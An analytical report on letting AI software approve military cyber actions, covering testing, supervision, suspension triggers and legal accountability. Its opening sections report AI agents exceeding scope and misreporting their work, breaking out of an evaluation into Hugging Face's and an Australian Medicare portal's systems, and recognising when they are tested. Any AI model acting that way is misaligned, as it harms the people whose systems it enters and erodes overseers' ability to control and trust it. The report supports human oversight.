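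OpenAI shelved an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026, saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of these behaviours but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blog argues that similar scores therefore mean the new model behaves worse, which is plausible but hard to prove. AISI does not appear to have published a test of whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its scope.

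Updates at that pace make retesting expensive for agents that carry out long operations. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated company network took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and take more than five years if done one at a time, though testers could run many at once. An approver that answers one short request at a time is much easier to retest, which is another reason to keep it separate from the acting system.

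### How far tests of commercial models apply to military systems

No armed force appears to have published a rate at which its AI agents exceed their orders, so the closest evidence comes from commercial models. Their percentages do not apply directly to an army's agent, which may have different training, instructions and tools and may work on a closed network. AISI also tested agents that could take many steps and use many tools. An automated approver that can only approve, reject or escalate has far fewer ways to exceed its scope, although it can still approve the wrong thing.

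AISI switched off the filters, which makes its test less like ordinary commercial use but possibly more like military use. A unit that wanted to use a commercial model to attack an adversary's network would need the supplier to remove or loosen filters designed to prevent such attacks. The unit would then depend more on its own permission checks.

The general finding that instructions are a weak barrier carries over better than any percentage from the simulations, because it has also appeared outside them. In July 2026, agents broke out of an internal OpenAI evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. These incidents show that agents can break through their limits, but they don't give a failure rate without a count of how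 often agents stayed within them. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, so even the company with the most control over the models' training added a barrier outside them.

Testing before use also misses problems that take time to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, notes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. It concludes that testing remains necessary but control should rest mainly on gradual deployment, monitoring and repeated authorization. For a commander, that means delegating a few low-risk approvals first and requiring a fresh decision before each extension.

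Lieutenant General Eubank's statement that none of US Army Cyber Command's agents have strayed is a start on such a record. To judge how much it proves, a commander would need to know how many independent chances to stray the agents had, how varied those chances were, and how likely staff were to notice a failure. Even if there were 300 independent chances and staff would have noticed every failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

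## Supervising automated approval and withdrawing it

Even thorough testing misses some wrong approvals, so a commander normally assigns someone to supervise the software once it is running. The supervisor can act on facts that the delegation order left out, such as the announcement of ceasefire talks. He can also notice a wrong approval and suspend the software before it repeats the mistake. To do either, he needs enough time, some information that doesn't come from the software, and the confidence to disagree with it.

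Air-defence crews have supervised automated approval for longer than anyone else. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, notes that the United States has for decades fielded weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. They include the Phalanx gun on warships, the Navy's Aegis system for tracking and shooting down aircraft and missiles, and the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system.

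### How crews set the conditions for automatic fire

A crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so it makes many of its decisions beforehand. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the modes available on Aegis and Patriot. A "track" is an object the radar is following. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code.

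| Mode | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | A sailor labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile, using its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | A soldier does the same |
| Automatic identification | The crew switches on rules that send IFF queries in a chosen area, label tracks, or remove clutter such as bad weather | The system labels each track |
| Recommended engagement | The system alerts the crew to threatening targets, and the crew decides whether to fire | The system ranks threatening targets, and the crew decides whether to fire |
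| Automatic engagement | The system fires at threats that meet preset parameters unless a human halts it | The system does the same |

In the last mode, the weapon approves its own actions, but the crew can still stop it. Phalanx works on the same principle. Its crew decides when to put the gun in automatic mode, and a sailor can order it to hold fire.

The Army and Navy used Patriot and Aegis differently, although the systems are similar. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. The Navy assigned several trained sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis could do it, and warned them that the equipment might be faulty. Even so, crews in both services have shot down aircraft by mistake.

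### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the loss of a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. As the aircraft began its descent on the way back to its base in Kuwait, a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen.

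The battery crew could have refused to fire but had little reason to doubt the system. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, including many that Iraq was not known to have. Training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and it had not loaded the codes for one IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. If the battery crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

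US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation, and the speed of automated action, was probably enough on its own to cause the shootdown. The British inquiry doesn't support so strong a claim. It listed eight contributory factors and found that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. It also reported that the crew launched the missile, so the case is better evidence about weak supervision than about a weapon firing without a human decision.

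Eleven days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had by then introduced measures meant to put humans firmly in control. A December 2004 article by Thomas Ricks, copied by the AI Incident Database, reported that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Several people can make the same mistake if their information comes from similar radars and software, so adding supervisors may add little protection.

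According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary didn't explain how they had done so or why the batteries misidentified the jet. The case therefore can't show whether the operators trusted the computer too much.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The board found the operating protocol "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack, but thought it a poor match for airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

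As with the Army's network alarms, a low error rate can mislead when real threats are rare. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, though many of those sorties never came near a Patriot. But Patriots engaged only nine missiles and those two aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes.

The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. The training matters as much as the controls. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

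### When humans approved the wrong target

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported it as military and descending, and humans approved the engagement.

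Human approval did not prevent the disaster. The crew disregarded correct information from the machine, which is the opposite of automation bias. But the case doesn't show that automatic engagement would have spared the airliner, because the same crew, under the same pressure, would have set the parameters that determined whether Aegis fired. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in software development and acquisition also contributed to the disaster.

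A 1991 Navy training manual shows a danger that Aegis shared with Patriot. It warned crews that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at any contact that didn't reply. If there was no time for that, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. A ship's crew may need such a rule to survive, but it means treating an aircraft with a broken transponder as hostile.

Aegis crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier and narrowly missed another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a Navy investigation described a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. By the time commanders saw the danger, it was too late to use "Bittersweet," the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. Investigators also blamed the cruiser's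 lack of opportunities to train with the rest of the carrier's group, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

These cases are too few, and their circumstances too different, to show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer. They do show that a supervisor can fail by distrusting a system that is correct as well as by trusting one that is mistaken.

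### How often do people follow bad advice?

Accident reports can't show how often supervisors wrongly trust a machine, because most such mistakes do no harm and nobody investigates them. Experiments can measure this, though under less realistic conditions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

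After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

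Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent at its peak for people with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little. If they are right, a brief introduction to AI could make supervisors more trusting without making them better at finding errors. The evidence is only a correlation, though, because nobody assigned participants to learn about AI.

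Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias because half of the advice was correct. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

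Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, when this mistake was impossible. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Cadets also switched more often when the AI was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 per cent). A commander should therefore tell her supervisors how thoroughly the software has been tested, and on what.

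Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education may explain the difference but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent right during practice compared with the public's 52 per cent, although the model adjusts for this.

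The study's other main finding is that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that supervisors often overrule good software. That figure is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 520 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, leaving nothing to change.

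Neither experiment resembles a long watch over reliable software, because the AI was wrong half the time and participants had good reason to stay alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the West Point study, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A supervisor whose software is right 99 times in 100 may therefore do worse than these participants. The experiments also did not measure failures to act when the software gives no warning. Those failures matter most for automated approval, because a wrong approval usually comes with no warning.

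### AI staff tools in wargames

Military wargames provide some evidence of how groups behave with AI staff tools. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game about Army operations in the Pacific, held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that ran on the language model GPT-4o. The team was discouraged from using it at first, but asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the organisers allowed it.

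The plan it produced looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this about 30 minutes into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course. They call the problem anchoring, where an early suggestion keeps influencing people's judgment after they have reason to drop it.

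In another exercise that month, student strategists planned a US response to a Chinese cyber attack. Neither their proposals nor Donovan's output mentioned Taiwan, and it was the instructor who noticed. Wilcox and Metcalf, who acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. One omission by a model that was already more than a year old is weak support for such a general claim. The exercise does show that a person's work and a tool's output can omit the same thing, and that comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

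Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem themselves before consulting AI. A supervisor can do the same by recording his own answer to a sampled request before he sees the software's decision. This takes longer than checking a decision already on the screen, so he can do it only for a small share of requests.

### How many errors will the supervisor see?

Suppose software gives 300 approvals an hour, of which 1 per cent are wrong. A supervisor needs two minutes to review each approval and can spend half his time on reviews, so he checks 15 an hour, or 5 per cent. If he picks them at random, the chance that he meets at least one error is

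1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 0.14

He therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of coming across at least one error in an hour, during which the software makes three on average. Over an eight-hour watch he checks 120 approvals and the chance rises to about 70 per cent, but by then the software has made about 24 errors. To have a 95 per cent chance within a single hour, he would have to check 298 of the 300 approvals.

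The calculation assumes that he recognises every error he looks at. If he misses half of them, the hourly chance falls to about 7 per cent. A commander can measure how many he misses by adding a few deliberately wrong approvals to his sample and blocking the actions they would authorise.

Random sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors, but it is the best available way to estimate the error rate, because every approval has the same chance of review. The supervisor is more likely to catch errors if he reviews the riskiest approvals. Suppose the software ranks its approvals by risk, and the top 15 contain half of all errors on average. Each of those 15 then has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and he has a 79 per cent chance of encountering at least one error in the hour.

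Checking the most doubtful cases works only if the ranking identifies them correctly. The Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a ranking based on how well tracks met those criteria would not have marked it as doubtful. The supervisor should therefore also check some cases at random, as well as those where an error would do the most harm, however confident the software is.

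The supervisor can also set alarms on total approvals, which require no review until something unusual happens. If approvals arrive independently at an average of 300 an hour, an alarm set at 360 would go off by chance about once in 100 days of continuous running. It would miss a doubling of the error rate if the total stayed near 300. It would also miss an adversary who makes 40 laptops in one supply office look infected, because the extra approvals would raise an average hour's total to only 340. A separate alarm for each office would catch that attack. If the software may isolate at most ten of the office's laptops, an alarm at five would alert him before the software reached that limit.

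| Method | Result in the example hour | Best use | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random approvals | 14% chance of meeting an error | Estimating the error rate | Most individual errors |
| 15 riskiest approvals | 79%, if the ranking works as supposed | Catching doubtful or serious cases | Errors made with high confidence |
| 10 riskiest and 5 random | About 66% on the same assumption | Everyday supervision | Rare errors, until many hours have passed |
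| Alarms on totals | No review unless an alarm goes off | Sudden bursts and repeated faults | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |

The mixed method with separate alarms for each office is a sensible default. But none of these methods checks an approval before the action happens, so they suit only actions that are reversible or do little harm.

### What should trigger a suspension

A supervisor may hesitate to switch off software that has worked well all week. The delegation order should therefore list events that require him to suspend it.

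| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The software crosses a redline | It approves an attack on a server in a neutral country | Suspend all its approvals after a single case |
| The error rate exceeds the plan | A supervisor finds four errors among 120 random checks | Suspend the type of task affected |
| Communications fail | The supervisor can't see approvals or send a stop command | Approve no new attacks; base defence follows its own rules |
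| The model changes | The supplier updates the software that scores evidence | Suspend until staff have tested the new version |
| The situation changes | Ceasefire talks begin, or allied forces arrive with unfamiliar equipment | Suspend the tasks affected until the commander reviews the order |

A request that the software refuses because of a redline is different, since the refusal shows that the check is working. The supervisor should still find out why the request came in, particularly if there are many like it.

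Some changes in the situation are easy to overlook, such as how long a computer has been running. Ding describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. An order can guard against this by suspending any software that has run longer than it did in testing.

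The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would have met two of these triggers before the aircraft appeared. It had lost much of its normal contact with headquarters, and it was using criteria designed for different threats. Suspending its authority to fire in self-defence would have exposed the crew to real anti-radiation missiles, so the commander might have done better to require a second source of information before it fired.

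### Who may suspend, and what happens to actions under way

Anyone on watch should be able to suspend the software without asking permission, since a mistaken suspension is usually easier to correct than a wrong attack. The software should also suspend itself when the trigger for suspension is a simple fact, such as a new version number. Only the commander should be able to restore the software's authority or loosen the order. The stop command has to reach the system that carries out approved actions as well as the approval queue, or that system may continue to use permissions it already has.

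In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) proposes moving authority between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control as the pace of fighting, the uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. She adds "human-near-the-loop" control, in which people continuously influence the system's goals and thresholds.

Annett rightly proposes that supervision should change during an operation. But the fighting may speed up, which is a reason to leave approval with the software, in the same hour that the risk of escalation rises, which is a reason to take it back. She doesn't explain which reason should prevail or who would decide. It is safer to treat these changes in supervision like suspensions, so that they happen automatically only when they increase human control.

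Suspending the software prevents new approvals but doesn't settle what happens to earlier ones. The order should give separate instructions for each stage an action can have reached:

- If the software has approved an action that hasn't started, cancel the permission and send the request to a human.
- If a reversible action is under way, reverse it when the approval looks wrong. Otherwise, let it end on schedule.
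- If stopping halfway would be dangerous, as with a software update or a convoy on a bridge, continue to the next safe stopping point.
- If the action is irreversible and too late to stop, warn anyone it may affect and tell the commander.

Someone must also check earlier approvals. If the software has been using a list with a faulty entry for six hours at 300 approvals an hour, up to 1,800 decisions may need review. Staff can search first for those that involved the faulty entry if the log records which facts the software used.

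### Restoring authority

The commander should treat restoration as a new delegation, because the suspension has shown that something in the old one was wrong. Before she signs, her staff should take these steps:

1. Find the cause, or exclude the whole class of cases in which the fault appeared.
2. Review the approvals given since the fault began, and correct those they can.
3. Repair the fault and test the repair on requests the developers haven't seen.
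4. Confirm that communications work and that the lists, codes and software version are current.
5. Set lower caps and a higher rate of review for the first days.

The commander also needs evidence that the new safeguards work in practice. The measures the Army adopted after the Tornado shootdown did not prevent Lieutenant White's death, and the soldiers involved had violated launch procedures. A rehearsal with a simulated friendly aircraft would test whether crews follow a new procedure when the system indicates an incoming missile.

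### The cost of suspending too readily

Suspending the software moves its work to people who may be unable to keep up. If one officer needs two minutes for each decision, she can decide 30 requests an hour. If 300 requests arrive during a one-hour suspension, 270 would still be waiting at the end of it, which is nine hours of work for her. If these were requests to isolate infected computers, the infection could keep spreading while they waited.

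The earlier comparison of errors with delay also applies to suspending the software. Suppose the software's error rate has risen to 5 per cent, the officer's is 1 per cent, and waiting for her does 5 units of harm per request. Suspending the software reduces harm only if an average error does more than 125 units of harm (5/0.04). If a backlog raises the harm from waiting to 50 units, the threshold rises to 1,250. For minor, reversible actions, software that has become much less accurate may therefore still do less harm than a long queue, but the calculation doesn't apply to redlines.

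A trigger that is too sensitive will also suspend software that is working as planned. The supervisor who checks 120 approvals at random in each eight-hour watch would see these results:

| Errors needed to suspend | Watches with a suspension if the true error rate is 1%, as planned | Watches with a suspension if it has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 98% |
| 3 | 12% | 94% |
| 4 | 3% | 86% |

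With three watches a day, the two-error rule would suspend sound software about once a day. Staff would soon stop taking the suspensions seriously, or would restore the software without looking for a cause. The four-error rule would suspend sound software about once every ten days and would still detect most large increases in the error rate, but it is slow. At a 5 per cent error rate, the software would make about 120 errors during the watch, so the commander still needs alarms on totals to catch sudden faults.

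An adversary may also try to cause a suspension by jamming the supervisor's link or sending unusual traffic that makes the software err, then attack while the officer works through the backlog. Narrow suspensions reduce this risk. If only one office's requests look wrong, the supervisor can suspend automated approval for that office and leave the rest running.

The commander should also keep enough trained people to handle the most urgent requests by hand, and have them practise with the software switched off. If her unit can't manage an hour without the software, she will find it very hard to withdraw its authority when she needs to.

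## Answering for an automated approval that goes wrong

Suspending an automated approver can prevent further mistakes, but someone still has to answer for the one it made. Answering can mean explaining the decision, paying for the damage or accepting punishment, and different people can do each. As Blycha and colleagues note, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that accountability can't pass to machines. That principle rules out holding the software accountable, but it doesn't settle which person should answer when nobody approved the individual action.

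The fictional order covering 12 enemy supply servers shows the difficulty. Suppose the commander's lawyers found the order sound, and the software handled 3,000 test requests without a wrong approval, though none involved an ambulance service. At 02:00 on Tuesday, the enemy army moves its fuel scheduling off server 7 and lends the machine to a city's ambulance service. Ambulance traffic, like fuel traffic, consists largely of vehicle numbers, routes and times, so the model that scores the evidence can't tell the two apart. At 11:00 it gives server 7 a score of 0.97, based on evidence collected at 07:00. The request meets every condition, so the software approves it. The disruption delays ambulances, and four patients die. It lasts two hours, until the duty officer learns what has happened and ends it.

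### What command responsibility covers

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes that she didn't order but should have prevented or punished. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires prosecutors to prove that:

- forces under her effective command and control committed a crime;
- she knew about it or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known";
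- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution;
- the crime resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I impose similar duties on commanders. The United States has joined neither treaty, but it accepts command responsibility as part of the law of war.

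The doctrine of command responsibility was a response to commanders who ignored atrocities by their soldiers. It gives commanders a reason to train, watch and punish their subordinates. The doctrine doesn't fit software, which can't form the intent that a crime requires and can't be punished. In the server 7 case, no subordinate committed a crime, so a charge of command responsibility fails at the first step.

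It would also fail if a lieutenant had approved the request on the same evidence, because an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not normally a war crime. Automation matters when the mistake is not honest. If the evidence had included a message naming the ambulance service, a lieutenant who read it and approved the attack anyway would probably have committed a war crime, and his commander might have had to answer for tolerating him. If software approves the same request, there is no guilty subordinate for the commander to answer for.

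In 2004 the appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. They required that information actually available to the superior had put him on notice of his subordinates' offences. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, therefore find little support in the case for an argument some lawyers might make, that a commander who knows what a system can do should have known what it would do. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, so the argument remains open at the International Criminal Court.

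Malik and colleagues also quote the judges' remark, about commanders who order an act, that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. The judges required awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. This part of the ruling may be the more relevant one, because signing a delegation order is closer to ordering attacks than to failing to restrain a soldier. By that standard, the commander in the server 7 case is not a criminal. If she meant the software to hit ambulances, she would be guilty of committing the crime herself, using the software as a weapon.

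Software can approve an attack and an attack tool can start it within a second, so the commander may get no warning before the first error. If she leaves the order delegating approvals in force after she learns that the model confuses ambulance traffic with fuel traffic, and the model repeats the error, a prosecutor has much better evidence of what she knew.

### What the state owes, and what the army can do

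A state is separately responsible to other states for the conduct of its armed forces. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) points out that this holds "irrespective of what executed the individual action". If the attack on server 7 broke international law, the commander's state owes reparation, even if no individual deserves punishment.

Malik and colleagues warn against confusing this rule with the one for private groups that a state supports. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping rebels, and even selecting their targets, was not enough to make the United States responsible for everything they did. That test doesn't apply to software used by a state's own cyber command. It is harder for victims to prove which state attacked them, and an agent that erases itself afterwards, as the US Army wants some of its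 offensive agents to do, would make this even more difficult.

Military discipline has a lower threshold than criminal law and can apply even when no war crime has occurred. A superior can relieve a US officer of command because he has lost confidence in her, and negligent dereliction of duty is an offence under US military law.

The USS Vincennes case shows that a state can compensate victims' families without prosecuting anyone. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. No officer faced a court martial, although humans had approved the shot.

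### The commander owns every result

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), an Air Force cyber officer, argues that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates and answer for everything the agents do. Nichols notes that an agent has "no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind to hold". The commander who fielded it therefore also bears the share of responsibility that a human subordinate would have carried.

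His rule makes a commander responsible for what she delegates to software, as she is for anything else she delegates, and gives her a reason to refuse a system she doesn't understand. It also fits existing doctrine and law. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, lists responsibility, authority and accountability as the three things a commander has. The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* makes the head of US Cyber Command, who must be a general or admiral, responsible for all the command's affairs relating to cyber operations.

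Nichols would start with about six officers, each commanding a unit of agents for a year. Each unit would have a staff of ten people, including a lawyer, a technical certifying officer and five noncommissioned officers. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations, move on to other non-kinetic effects, and stop short of kinetic force (bombs, bullets and missiles). He also wants units to control some of their own models so that a commander can examine and retrain them. His practical evidence comes partly from a hobby project, a set of agents in his basement that search for underpriced computer hardware, and he acknowledges that this experience doesn't carry over to combat.

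In the server 7 case, his rule immediately identifies the officer who must explain the attack to her superiors and correct the fault. It is less convincing as a reason to punish her. She vetted the targets, tested the software and limited the damage, and another careful officer would have done the same. If she loses her career anyway, other officers may avoid automation even where it is safer, or conceal its errors.

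Nichols also gives an example of how hard it is for a commander to predict an agent's mistakes. In tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts. It then failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who had seen only the robotics results would have had little reason to expect the failure.

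Server 7 also exposes a weakness in where Nichols stops. The attack involved no kinetic force, but four people died.

### Everyone answers for a part

A commander who is held responsible for everything that goes wrong must answer for many choices that other people made. The Cove describes an Australian commander with 90 seconds to act on a target recommendation from a partner's model. He did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it. Developers, testers and certifying officials have more time and often know more about the model. If they can prevent an error and he can't, holding only him responsible gives the wrong person the incentive to be careful.

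Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that nobody needs to understand or own a whole system, but that a named person or role must be responsible for each claim and each remaining uncertainty. For the server order, the developer could sign for the accuracy of the score, and the head of testing could sign for the range of cases tried. A certifying official could sign that this version suits this task, and an intelligence officer could sign that the target list is current. The commander would sign that the operation is worth the remaining risk. Each of the five would be fully responsible for one decision, rather than sharing the blame for the result.

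Nichols accepts part of this. He wants officials from the armed services to validate a model before a unit receives it, and technical officers to check it again if the unit retrains it. But he leaves the risk with the commander. The standards for judging such officials are still being written. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act orders a Pentagon team to develop a framework covering model performance, testing and security.

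Whether sharing responsibility helps in the case of server 7 depends on facts not yet given. If the developer knew that the model confused ambulance and fuel traffic and didn't tell anyone, the developer is at fault. If an intelligence officer had warned that the enemy lends servers to civilian services, the testers should have included such servers in their tests. But if everyone did competent work and nobody had reason to think of ambulances, the responsibility is divided among five people who each did nothing wrong. Without clear assignments, they could also blame each other, which Dykstra calls "distributed unaccountability".

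### A gap that no assignment closes

Some philosophers would say this was predictable. Andreas Matthias in 2004 and Robert Sparrow in 2007 argued that it is unfair to blame someone for an outcome she could neither control nor foresee. A learning system's developers don't choose each of its responses, and its commander can't predict them. The machine can't bear blame either. On this view, naming the commander as responsible only creates a scapegoat, and although a state may pay the families of the four patients, nobody has wronged them in a way that would justify punishment.

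*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that the commander did have control, because she chose whether to activate the system and nothing would have happened if she had left it off. This shows that she helped cause the deaths, but so did whoever connected the attack tool to the network. Blame also requires that she could have foreseen the harm, or should have looked for it.

A better reply is that she could foresee errors in general, though not this one. It is fair to hold her responsible for setting the minimum score at 0.95 and for how well she limited the harm an error could do. If those choices were reasonable, nobody deserves blame. That is uncomfortable, but it also happens when people make the decision. In 2003 a human crew fired a Patriot missile that killed two British airmen, and American investigators found no negligence.

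Automation creates a real gap in responsibility when software does something that would have been a crime if a human had done it, such as attacking a server after receiving proof that it dispatches ambulances. Software has replaced the person who would have been guilty. A government could exploit this by having software give the approvals that its officers would be afraid to give. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would hold states responsible for harm from autonomous weapons without requiring proof of any individual's guilt. Her proposal would help victims get compensation, but it wouldn't condemn anyone.

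Nichols is right that the commander should answer first, if answering means explaining the decision and putting it right. Punishment should depend on what each person did, including the people who built and tested the software. If a human could commit a crime by making a decision badly, automating it removes the person who would be guilty, which is one more reason to make it a reserved decision.

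### The record an investigator needs

Investigators can't judge fault without a record of what the software did and what people knew. The Cove suggests reviewing each AI-derived strike and recording the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Nichols would require units to keep records of model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions. The record of an automated approval must include seven items.

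| Item | What to keep for server 7 | Question about fault |
|---|---|---|
| Order in force | The signed order and every amendment, with times | Did the commander permit this attack, or had somebody loosened her terms? |
| Model version | The exact software that scored and checked the request, with its test results | Did testers examine this version, or had somebody changed it since? |
| Request | The target, effect and duration, and who asked | Did the team describe the target honestly? |
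| Evidence | The 07:00 traffic itself, its source and the score of 0.97 | Did anything in it reveal the ambulance service? |
| Decision | The result and time of each check | Did the software apply the order correctly? |
| Human interventions | What the duty officer saw, and when he acted | Could he have ended the disruption sooner? |
| Effect | When the service failed and returned, and whom this harmed | Did the attack tool do only what the software had approved? |

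A single log entry can change who is blamed. If the model version differs from the one that was tested, investigators will want to know who installed the update and why nobody suspended the order. If the duty officer received a report about the ambulances at 11:20 and waited until 13:00 to act, he has to explain the delay.

Keeping the traffic matters more than keeping the score, because nobody can tell from 0.97 alone whether the ambulance service's name was in the data. The unit should also keep a working copy of the model so that investigators can submit the same request again. Without one, they can't do this if a supplier hosts the model and later retires it.

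Dykstra warns against accepting a model's written explanation as evidence and recommends that a system not control the record of its own actions. In practice, a separate team should run the log and prevent the approver from editing old entries.

A commander can test the record before anything goes wrong. Dykstra proposes measuring "evidence linkage", meaning whether an auditor can trace each claim behind an action to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. He also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time a system takes to detect that something it relied on is no longer true. For server 7, this latency was about 11 hours, from the change of use at 02:00 until the duty officer intervened at 13:00.

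### What Congress must be told about cyber operations

US law adds a duty to report some operations to Congress, whether or not anything went wrong. Under section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours after any "sensitive military cyber operation". Offensive and defensive operations can both qualify if they meet three conditions:

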